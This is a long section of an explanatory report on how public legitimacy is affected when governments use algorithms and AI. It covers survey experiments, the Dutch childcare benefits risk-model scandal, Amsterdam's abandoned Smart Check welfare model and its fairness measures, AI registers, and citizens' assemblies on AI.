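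Arnesen and Peters (2017), in *The Legitimacy of Representation*, used a survey experiment in Norway to test how much people's acceptance of a decision depends on who the decision makers are, how they got the position and what they decided. In Pitkin's terms, the experiment compares the effects of descriptive representation, formal representation and the outcome. People were more willing to accept a decision from a group of people like themselves, and this likeness partly offset the drop in acceptance when they didn't want the decision.

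In experiments and a real-world case, Peter Esaiasson and his colleagues at the University of Gothenburg compared ways politicians can respond to the public. People were more willing to accept a decision when politicians listened to them and explained it than when politicians followed majority opinion. But this worked only if people believed the politicians had paid attention to them, and those who lost found that hard to believe. This limits Tyler's findings on fair treatment, which he drew from encounters with police and courts.

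### When an algorithm decides

None of these committees involved AI. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, used the same method to study non-human decision makers. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read a text of about 250 words on how the EU divides up its annual budget. One group read that EU politicians made the decision, as they do now. A second read that an algorithm made it alone, and a third that an algorithm suggested a budget that politicians then passed. All three groups saw the same pie chart of the spending.

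The respondents rated four things on scales from 1 to 5: whether citizens had a say (input legitimacy), whether the process was fair and appropriate (throughput legitimacy), whether it would achieve the EU's goals, and whether they accepted and agreed with the decision. The last two belong to output legitimacy. Starke and Lünich expected the algorithm to score higher than the politicians on both, because many people think of computers as objective, but it scored lower.

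Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked similar questions about where to put wind turbines. Their 1,205 German respondents matched the population in age, sex and education. In one version a citizens' council picked suitable areas, and in the other an AI system did. A regional authority made the final choice in both.

The table shows how many points each arrangement with an algorithm scored above or below the human one on the five-point scale. Chance could easily explain the differences in brackets.

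| What people rated | EU budget, algorithm alone | EU budget, algorithm suggests and politicians pass | Wind turbines, AI suggests and authority approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say | −0.49 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| Fair and appropriate process | −0.35 | (−0.07) | (−0.01) |
| Will achieve its goals | −0.22 | (−0.08) | (+0.01) |
| Accept and agree with the decision | −0.35 | (+0.03) | (−0.06) |

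The largest difference in the table, −0.49, is for three statements, including one that "people like me" could influence the process. Respondents who read about politicians making the decision gave these statements an average of 1.90, where 1 means no agreement at all. With the algorithm in charge, the average was about 1.4. Respondents felt they had almost no say over the EU budget when politicians decided, and even less when an algorithm did. The drop is only an eighth of the scale's full range, but it is more than half of the 0.9 points by which the average could have fallen.

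Leaving the final decision to politicians undid most of the damage, but people still felt they had lost a say. The wind study found the same pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the human version included a citizens' council, which is more participation than German planning usually offers. The AI version's lower score may therefore reflect the missing council, as Lünich and colleagues acknowledge. The gap might have been smaller if they had compared the AI with an ordinary planning office.

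The respondents also saw little difference between the two wind procedures. Those who read about the AI rated the size of technology's role at about 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with about 3.2 for those who read about the council. In the budget experiment, average ratings on a similar question differed by two points between the politicians and the mixed arrangement. If respondents barely noticed that a machine was involved, it's unsurprising that they judged the two wind procedures much the same. The finding that people accept AI as long as humans sign off therefore rests mainly on the budget study, whose volunteers had more education than the German public.

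Half of the wind respondents also read a statement by the economics minister, Robert Habeck, describing energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. Lünich and colleagues tested whether a threat to national security makes people more willing to let AI help decide. They found no evidence that it does, so the result gives governments no reason to expect that alarm can substitute for consent. But the test was weak, because it took place in the summer of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and even respondents who hadn't read the statement saw some threat to security in the matter.

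Respondents' existing attitudes mattered at least as much as what they read. Those who scored one point higher on trust in politicians rated citizens' say about 0.24 points higher, which is roughly the gap between the council and the AI. Those who were one point more favourable to wind power rated the fairness of the process nearly half a point higher.

### Telling people that the AI is ethical

If existing attitudes matter this much, a government may not gain much by describing its safeguards. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest describe two experiments testing whether officials can convince citizens that a particular AI project deserves their trust. They took their list of safeguards from the EU's expert group on AI. In the first experiment, which had 12 groups, some respondents read that the project complied with the law, read that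 it avoided harm and could explain its results, or read how it gathered data. In the second, which had eight groups, the information covered human oversight, non-discrimination and technical robustness.

In the team's 2023 results, information about ethical AI made little or no difference to people's trust in the projects. People's existing attitudes, including how much they trusted the government, predicted that trust much better.

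The experiments tested descriptions of safeguards, so they don't show that the safeguards themselves are useless. Someone who distrusts the government has little reason to believe its account of its own good conduct, but she might change her mind after an official corrected an error in her case. The link with trust in government is only a correlation, because researchers cannot assign trust at random. People who trust the government may differ from others in many ways that also affect how they see AI.

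Information can raise trust in other settings. In *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, Chen et al. (2026) told people about a digital service called My County Hub to see whether trust in a company would carry over to the government. It did not, but learning about the service generally increased trust in government, whichever version of the message people received. This finding is exploratory, and the study did not test ethical AI. The results may differ from those of Kleizen and colleagues because the Kenyans heard about something the government could do for them, while Kleizen and colleagues offered assurances about risks that many people may not have considered.

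### How much carries over to real decisions

People who say in a questionnaire that a council's decision should stand give up no money by saying so, and they haven't lost a benefit or a job because of the decision. In the 12-country study they don't live under it either, because the article described a council in a neighbouring municipality. Their answers show how onlookers judge other people's government. For people bound by a real AI rule, acceptance means complying with it, or at least not suing, protesting or voting out whoever made it.

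The format could exaggerate or understate the effect of a committee's make-up. It may exaggerate the effect because the experiment tells readers who is on the committee, which they might never learn in ordinary life. But a respondent reads one article once, whereas a photograph of an all-male meeting can circulate for weeks and anger people who would have been indifferent to a sentence in a survey.

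Harassment is also an unusually easy issue, because most readers can guess which decision would help women. Few AI rules are like that. Women disagree about face recognition and data centres, and so do nurses and residents of the same town. When a group is divided, readers learn less about what it wants from seeing some of its members on a committee. The committee's makeup might then have less effect on what people think of the decision, though they could still value the inclusion.

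Most of the evidence comes from a fairly small part of the world. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Of these, 28 per cent covered the United States, and 9 or 10 per cent each covered Germany and the United Kingdom. Only about one in eight used a survey experiment. Nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, which can show who is worried about AI but not what would make them less worried.

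The committee experiments have been run in a wider range of countries. Kao, Lust and colleagues (2024), in *Female Representation and Legitimacy*, ran one in Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia because nobody had tested the effect in less democratic and more patriarchal countries. Clayton and colleagues report that the results were similar to the American ones, so the preference for mixed committees is probably not limited to rich democracies. The research covered here includes no comparable set of experiments on algorithms, and two studies of Germans are a weak basis for predicting how Brazilians or Indians would react to an automated budget.

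### Whether a diverse panel can make a bad decision look fair

A ministry might want to use software to cut disability benefits, knowing that the software makes many mistakes. It could appoint an advisory board, half of whose members are disabled people who already favour the plan, and get the board's approval. Going by the experiments, many people would then think better of the cuts than if a board with no disabled members had approved them, even though the software would make just as many mistakes.

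Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo warn that politicians who want to roll back a group's rights could manipulate public opinion by putting members of that group on the body that decides. They suggest that men may have taken the women's presence as a cue that lower penalties were right for women, even though the decision took protections away from women.

The men's reasoning makes some sense, because a person who knows little about an issue has some reason to trust a decision more if the people it affects helped to make it. But that trust is justified only if the members had the power to change the result and weren't picked for their agreement, and a newspaper reader usually can't check either condition.

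The public has some protection against this. Pacific Standard's *To Most People, All-Male Lawmaking Bodies Are Seen as Less Legitimate* reports that the benefit disappeared in a preliminary test with one woman and seven men, so a single token member may not be enough. However, a determined minister can find four like-minded people almost as easily as one. The people who stand to lose also seem harder to persuade, but if they are a small minority, as disabled claimants are, the minister may need only the approval of everyone else.

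Including enough members of a group can change how a body works, as well as how the public sees it. Megalokonomou (2026) studied five-judge panels at a supreme court, where judges were assigned almost at random. The share of women had no detectable effect until at least three of the five judges were women. Panels with more women also took longer, especially over complex cases, which she reads as a sign of more thorough deliberation. Longer deliberation doesn't guarantee a better judgment, however. On a committee that is half female, the share of women falls between two in five, where she detected no effect, and three in five, where she did. Such a committee might therefore reassure the public without working any differently.

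Respondents judged both the process and the decision. Those who rated a process as fairer because it included women may be right. Christiano's argument for an equal say supports them, and Clayton and colleagues call the anger at all-male panels a genuine grievance. It is harder to defend people who thought better of the decision itself, because its content did not change. The same problem arises with the EU budget, which respondents thought less likely to achieve its goals when an algorithm had drawn it up, although the pie chart was identical. The choice of decision-maker can therefore reduce support for a good allocation or increase support for a bad one.

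A body that wants to deserve the credit it gets for its membership could publish who chose the members, what they could block and how each of them voted. Pacific Standard asks whether people would still accept a ruling against women's interests if every woman on the court had dissented. If not, publishing the votes would make it much harder to use a diverse panel just for appearance.

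## The Dutch welfare algorithms

People in the survey experiments judged decisions that did not affect them, but the people in two Dutch cases had much more at stake. In the first, the national tax authority used a risk model to help choose which parents to check for errors and fraud, and wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of families. In the second, the city of Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud model that would avoid such failures, but abandoned it after testing it on real applicants.

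### How the tax authority scored parents

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it when the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the scheme. A benefits office within the tax authority awards the allowance, pays it out and reclaims it from parents who weren't entitled to it. In 2013 the office introduced a risk classification model that, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. Officials then manually reviewed the applications it selected.

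Nationality entered the score in at least two ways. A government letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, lists one indicator for whether the applicant was Dutch and another for how long ago she got her citizen service number. People born in the Netherlands get this number as babies and immigrants get it when they arrive, so an adult with a recent number has probably come from abroad. The data protection authority found that the office used applicants' nationality in the model from at least March 2016 to October 2018. It judged this discriminatory, and unnecessary because less intrusive methods were available. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other violations, including keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationality.

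Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) goes further and calls the practice racial profiling. It also describes a "discriminatory loop", which can arise in any model that learns from past checks. If officials check foreign parents more often, they find more of those parents' mistakes, and the model learns to rate foreign parents as even riskier. But showing that the model discriminated does not establish how many families fell into debt because of it.

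### From a flag to a debt

A high score affected payments only through an official, who reviewed the file and could ask for evidence, stop the payments and decide that the parent had not been entitled to earlier ones. Officials read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid a small part of her own share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. The highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. If the parent couldn't repay the money, the office could take it out of her other benefits.

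Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports on a mother from whom the office reclaimed large sums in 2007 and again from 2011 to 2017, partly by withholding her housing, healthcare and child benefits. The repeated recoveries left the family in severe financial distress. In November 2026, a court in The Hague held that the state could have foreseen this, and that it was liable to her children because it had not given enough weight to their interests. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and did not make the state liable to every affected child.

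Another mother, Leysner, told the journalist Heikkilä that she had thought her first tax bill was a big mistake. The affair lasted nine years for her. During that time she separated from her children's father and suffered depression and burnout, which she attributed to the bill and to her own mother's cancer.

The recoveries in the Hague case began six years before the benefits office had a risk model, so the model did not start that family's troubles. The model influenced whom officials examined, while the law and the courts determined how much parents had to repay for a mistake. If the office had picked files by lottery under the same law, it would still have ruined families, though probably fewer immigrant ones. If the law had let parents repay only what they could not justify, a biased model would still have wronged the people it selected, but most of them would have faced an unpleasant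 inspection rather than years of debt.

Officials also discriminated without using the model. They pursued every customer of some childcare providers they suspected. In November 2019 an advisory committee wrote of "institutional bias" at the office, according to the national human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

### How it came to light

Childcare businesses raised the alarm. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after the authority stopped allowances for half its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated, and the data protection authority opened an inquiry. The public learned of the risk model in 2019, six years after the office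 introduced it. The office's managers shut the model down in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law, according to another letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen.

In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend Onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and blamed lawmakers and the courts as well as the benefits office. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet took responsibility and resigned in January 2021. Two months later his party again won the most seats in parliament, and he stayed in office.

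Parents who were Dutch citizens could at least vote in that election, but those without Dutch nationality could not, even though their nationality had counted against them in the model. The non-Dutch parents had no formal representation in the body that made the law, and the office gave them neither a fair hearing nor reasons they could understand.

### Compensation, and a dispute over who was harmed

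By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). The scheme pays damages of a quarter of the amount a parent lost, plus €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted, with a minimum total award of €30,000. The average award was €40,418. According to official answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026), about 60 per cent of victims received only the minimum, and payments totalled more than €1.7 billion.

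The number of real victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC*, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. If they are right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims. The ministry replied that nobody could establish a number without reassessing every file (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The ministry will not reclaim the compensation. *NRC* also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the generous recognition had delayed help for people the state had harmed.

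This dispute makes one of the ministry's figures hard to interpret. About 14,740 parents failed a quick first test but were recognised after a fuller assessment, in which a caseworker heard their story. The hearing may have uncovered injustices that the quick check of the records missed, or assessors may have become too willing to approve claims.

Much of the redress is unfinished. In September 2026, Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling many claims for additional damage was completing about 300 a month. The foundation needs to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The same month, victims learned that a promised review of every case in which authorities had taken children from affected families would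 not go ahead for now. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes their anger and their appeal to the responsible minister to carry out the review.

### What the affected families did next

Little evidence exists on whether the scandal changed how these families vote or how much they trust the state, but their actions are better documented. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, several dozen people complained to the human rights institute in early 2021 that the office had been discriminatory as well as harsh, which led the institute to open its own investigation. By the end of 2025, the compensation office had received 19,903 formal objections to its decisions. It accepted 37 per cent of those it ruled on, in whole or in part.

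Many of the families went back to the state that had harmed them, but a payment of at least €30,000 gave them good reason to apply even if they didn't trust the office. In satisfaction surveys, parents gave good marks to the caseworkers who guided them through the assessment. This fits Tyler's findings on fair treatment but is little evidence of how they viewed the government. About 360 assessments remained open, some because the office couldn't reach the parents, who may have been avoiding the state or may have moved.

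Research on benefit recipients in general suggests that trust would be hard to win back with promises. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. Amsterdam met the same resistance when it presented its own algorithm.

### Smart Check and the people it would judge

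Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to replace the caseworkers' first review. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. They estimated that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

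The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score. The model sent anyone who scored above 0.56 for further investigation, but it could not reject an application.

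The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council did not. This is a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent the interests of the people the model would judge. City staff presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021 and met it twice more. Its comments led them to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. Only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, it argued, so scoring all of them was disproportionate. (The model looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so it could have found problems in more than 3 per cent.)

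The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought that the council's members were too emotional about the benefits system ever to agree and that they feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one. They also disputed whether the city should score applicants at all, while the designers were working on how to score them fairly. The council had descriptive representation and a hearing, and its advice changed the design, but it could not stop the project.

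Elected politicians also had little say. The city council learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### Four ways to measure fairness

The first version of the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

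Whether a model treats two groups equally depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants whom the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
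| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of people who did not need investigating whom the model flags anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

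An example shows why this choice leaves other inequalities in place. Suppose 200 people apply for welfare from the north of a city and 200 from the south. Errors appear in 40 of the northern applications and 80 of the southern ones. A model finds half the errors in each area and wrongly flags 20 people in each.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Applications with an error | 40 | 80 |
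| Rightly flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 20 |
| False positive share | 20 of 200 = 10% | 20 of 200 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | 20 of 40 = 50% | 20 of 60 = 33% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 160 = 12.5% | 20 of 120 = 16.7% |

The model is perfectly fair by Amsterdam's measure, but residents of both areas have valid complaints. Half of the flags in the north are wrong, compared with a third in the south. People in the south who filled in their forms correctly are more likely to be investigated than people in the north who did the same.

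The city could address the southerner's complaint by cutting the wrongful flags in the south to 15, which would make the false positive rate 12.5 per cent in both areas. But then the model would wrongly flag 10 per cent of all northern applicants and only 7.5 per cent of southern ones. The false discovery rates would also move further apart, to 50 per cent in the north and 27 per cent in the south.

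The conflict follows from a simple identity:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of applicants without an error

If the last term differs between two groups, no model can equalise the other two measures unless it wrongly flags nobody. A more accurate model would narrow the gaps by making fewer mistakes in both groups, but people would still have to decide which gap matters most.

Applied to Amsterdam's figures, the identity implies that about 47 per cent of Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating. Those rates reflect the judgements of city staff, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been too quick to find errors in non-Dutch applicants' files, some wrongful flags would count as correct, and every measure in the table would be inaccurate.

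Choosing between the measures means deciding who should bear the burden of the model's mistakes. This decision is closer to what Christiano calls an aim than to a technical means, and officials made it without a vote of the elected council.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city reweighted the training data to equalise its chosen measure. Among past applicants who had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. Among those who had not needed it, the city did the reverse. This weakened the model's association between non-Western applicants and errors. In tests, the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model seemed about 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

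But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as one would expect from the arithmetic. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had similarly warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

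In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, this time with consequences for the applicants. The model flagged more people than caseworkers would have and was hardly better at picking cases that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so the bias had reversed since the first tests.

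Lighthouse Reports offers a plausible explanation for the excess flags. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flag only about 7 per cent of applicants, so the 0.56 threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, since 1,600 applications yielded few wrongful flags in each group, but a city needs to be able to tell chance from discrimination before it can assure applicants that it treats them equally.

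De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The elected council had not voted on Smart Check, but the prospect of criticism from the council helped end the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

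Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the result, since possible discrimination was one reason her group had opposed the pilot. The system remained unfair after the pilot stopped, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose own mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. Van der Vliet says her group had always called the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with benefits that lag behind the cost of living, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients.

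### Whether public registers repair such failures

A common response to hidden algorithms is to make governments list them. Amsterdam was among the first cities to publish such a register, and in 2023 it also added Smart Check to the national one. The current entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, dates from September 2025 and marks the system as out of use. Yet it still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and fairer to most groups than the existing process. It omits the pilot's results, which contradict the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second, so residents cannot learn from the register why the city abandoned the model.

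Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. The entries list each system's purpose, users and developer, but give little information on how officials use its output, what training they receive or how often it is wrong. Almost a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. One tool that flags high-risk travellers uses 28 banks of personal data, but its entry has almost no information on how border officers review the flags. The paper concludes that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can learn that a system exists but not how to challenge what it does to them.

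About 86 per cent of the Canadian systems are for government employees, not the public. Many are ordinary office tools for searching, translating or summarising documents. But a tool for employees can still affect the public, as the Dutch childcare model and Smart Check did.

The register may also be incomplete. It covers 42 of more than 200 federal organisations and has no entry named Chinook, a system that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications. Das and colleagues allow that the system may be listed under another name, but an applicant searching for "Chinook" still wouldn't find it. They studied the register, not the systems, so they can't say how many of the 409 harm anyone.

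Registers are inexpensive, and journalists and lawyers can use them to work out what to ask for. But outsiders learned how Smart Check performed because Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, and the city then ran tests on its own data and shared the results for each group. A register would come closer to informing outsiders this well if it had to include error rates by group, pilot results and the name of an office that can reverse a decision.

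An accurate register entry in 2013 would have revealed that the childcare model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and somebody might have challenged this years before the press did. The entry would not have changed the rule that a parent could lose a whole year's allowance over a small gap in her records. That rule was already public, and the courts upheld it until 2019.

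## Public consultations and citizens' assemblies on AI

Amsterdam heard from a 15-member council about a single welfare model. A government that wants the whole country's views on AI usually publishes a call for comments, which anyone may answer. The people who answer tend to have a stake in the subject or strong views about it. Some public bodies instead hold a citizens' assembly and choose its members by lot. Organisers hope the lottery will reach people who wouldn't answer a call, but those selected can decline to take part.

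### Who answers an open call

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares open calls for public comment on AI in three countries. Australia's industry department asked how to support responsible AI. Colombia's science ministry asked for comments on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically and sustainably. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the numbers the model learned in training and run it.

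| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 5 weeks in 2024 | 9 weeks in 2023 | 9 days in 2024 |
| Comments | 326 | 510, of which 447 published | 73 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 74%, firms 9%, research bodies 8% | Individuals 36%, firms 24%, research bodies 15% (of those published) | Academics 58%, private sector 25%, public sector 11% |
| What the government did with them | Said it had listened, without details | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group | Said they had improved the roadmap, without showing how |

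The consultations drew roughly one comment per million residents in the United States and Colombia, and 20 per million in Australia. The governments put unequal effort into reaching the public. In the United States, the NTIA announced its call in an official journal and in speeches at Washington think tanks. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and respondents left most of them blank. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the call opened but did not attach it to the call, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. Australia also held 11 roundtables and an online town hall, with about 550 participants in total. But it released no details about the participants, so outsiders can't tell whether these events reached a wider public. A royal commission reported on the Robodebt scandal during the Australian consultation, and Aaronson and Moreno think this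 may have made people keener to take part.

Colombia's form asked people about their line of work, so a lecturer who responded as a private citizen counts as an academic. Even so, four in five respondents claimed expertise in education, research or innovation, and the ministry had already consulted academics and business leaders separately. Three-quarters of the American comments came from individuals, but that doesn't make them representative. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that most of these individuals had a stake in the dispute over open models, and the anonymous ones strongly favoured openness.

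It is also hard to tell whether the comments had any effect. In its final report, the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being, but it did not show how the comments had influenced this advice, so it might have reached the same conclusion without them. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the call for comments closed and kept the draft's structure and content. When Aaronson and Moreno asked about this, the ministry replied that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones.

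Aaronson and Moreno placed the three governments on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation. The scale rises from informing people to consulting them, involving them throughout the process, collaborating with them on the options, and finally empowering them by promising to carry out what they decide. After consulting, they added two steps, acknowledging comments and being responsive to them. They found that all three governments informed and consulted people and acknowledged their comments, but that none went further.

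This seems harsh on Australia. Its government answered particular suggestions, including one from an anonymous individual, and set up its expert group after many people had asked for specialised oversight. The government did respond to some extent, although the expert group gave the public no further say.

An open call can still help a ministry find mistakes in a draft, because specialists are the people most likely to respond. The comments become a problem when officials treat them as evidence of public opinion, or as consent. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which only 32 per cent of people thought their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a public consultation. People who expect officials to ignore them have little reason to spend an evening on 52 sub-questions, so low expectations probably narrow the pool of respondents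 further.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The University of Geneva helped organise it, and Demoscan, an association that specialises in assemblies chosen by lot, designed and ran the process. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures on who dropped out.

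The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter with a link to a survey about AI, which also asked whether they would spend two weekends on the assembly.

| | People | Share of those invited | University-level education | Live in canton of Vaud | On the political right (8–10 out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 7,000 | 100% | | | |
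| Answered the survey | 734 | 10.5% | 44.0% | 17.3% | 11.2% |
| Willing and able to attend | 177 | 2.5% | 49.2% | 26.6% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 0.6% | 37.5% | 22.5% | 8.1% |

The people willing to attend were better educated than those who only answered the survey, more likely to live in Vaud, where EPFL is, and less likely to be on the right. The organisers corrected for this with a weighted draw. For example, if 60 of 100 volunteers have degrees but only 40 per cent of the population does, a 20-member assembly should have eight graduates and 12 others. Each graduate therefore gets an 8 in 60 chance of a place (about 13 per cent), and everyone else gets a 12 in 40 chance (30 per cent). The organisers weighted the draw by age, sex, education and political position at the same time, and replaced dropouts in the same way.

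The correction worked for education and partly for politics. It worked less well for geography, because a few refusals can skew a small group. Jura, a canton of about 74,000 people, had eight members, while Geneva, with about half a million, had six.

A weighted draw can correct only for characteristics the organisers know about. The members without degrees had all chosen to spend four days talking about AI. If people who did not respond to the invitation letter were more hostile to AI, or more afraid of it, giving volunteers without degrees a better chance of a place would not make up for the missing opinions. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little. The members also voted regularly, most lived in households with enough money, and very few were unemployed.

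An assembly can match the population in age and education but still miss people who have given up on politics. Their absence matters a great deal if the concern is that citizens who feel shut out will turn against AI. Still, about one in 40 of the people EPFL invited was willing to attend, a far higher rate than the NTIA's one comment per million Americans.

A simple lottery can also leave out small minorities. If a group makes up 3 per cent of the population, a lottery for 40 places will select none of its members about 30 per cent of the time (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30). An open call at least lets such a group speak for itself, and a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council reserves a place for it.

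### What the Swiss members proposed

The members spent the first weekend hearing from experts and two members of the national parliament, then sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend they reduced these to five issues, drafted proposals in groups and agreed on the final wording together. They made 20 proposals, some for politicians and some for society at large. These included a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. The members also asked for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people would keep meeting in person.

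Safety goals were less prominent in the proposals than in the survey. Of the 734 respondents, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59 per cent for job losses. The members' preamble calls for limits on what AI systems can decide for themselves, but none of the proposals would restrict the training of powerful models, while a whole issue is devoted to work. Citizens who fear losing control of AI won't necessarily propose the rules that safety researchers want, especially when the organisers ask them about AI in general.

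On the participation scale, the organisers involved 40 people deeply, but nobody with power over these matters, including the Swiss state, had promised to act on the proposals or even to answer them. In the final report of February 2026, the EPFL AI Center calls the proposals a working basis for academic, institutional and political reflection. It plans to publicise them and explore how they could contribute to future debates.

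### Belgium's panel and Ireland's proposal

Belgium's government convened a citizens' assembly in 2024, while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April to discuss how the EU should handle AI. But negotiators had agreed on the substance of the EU's AI Act the previous December, and the European Parliament passed it in March, while the assembly was still at work. Despite the government's sponsorship, the members could therefore hope to influence how governments applied the law and what they did next, but not what the law said.

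Ireland has more experience with citizens' assemblies than most countries, but it has not yet held one on AI. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee made 85 recommendations on AI, according to the national broadcaster, RTÉ. One called for a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* describes the assembly's purpose as inclusive dialogue and democratic input on policy and ethics.

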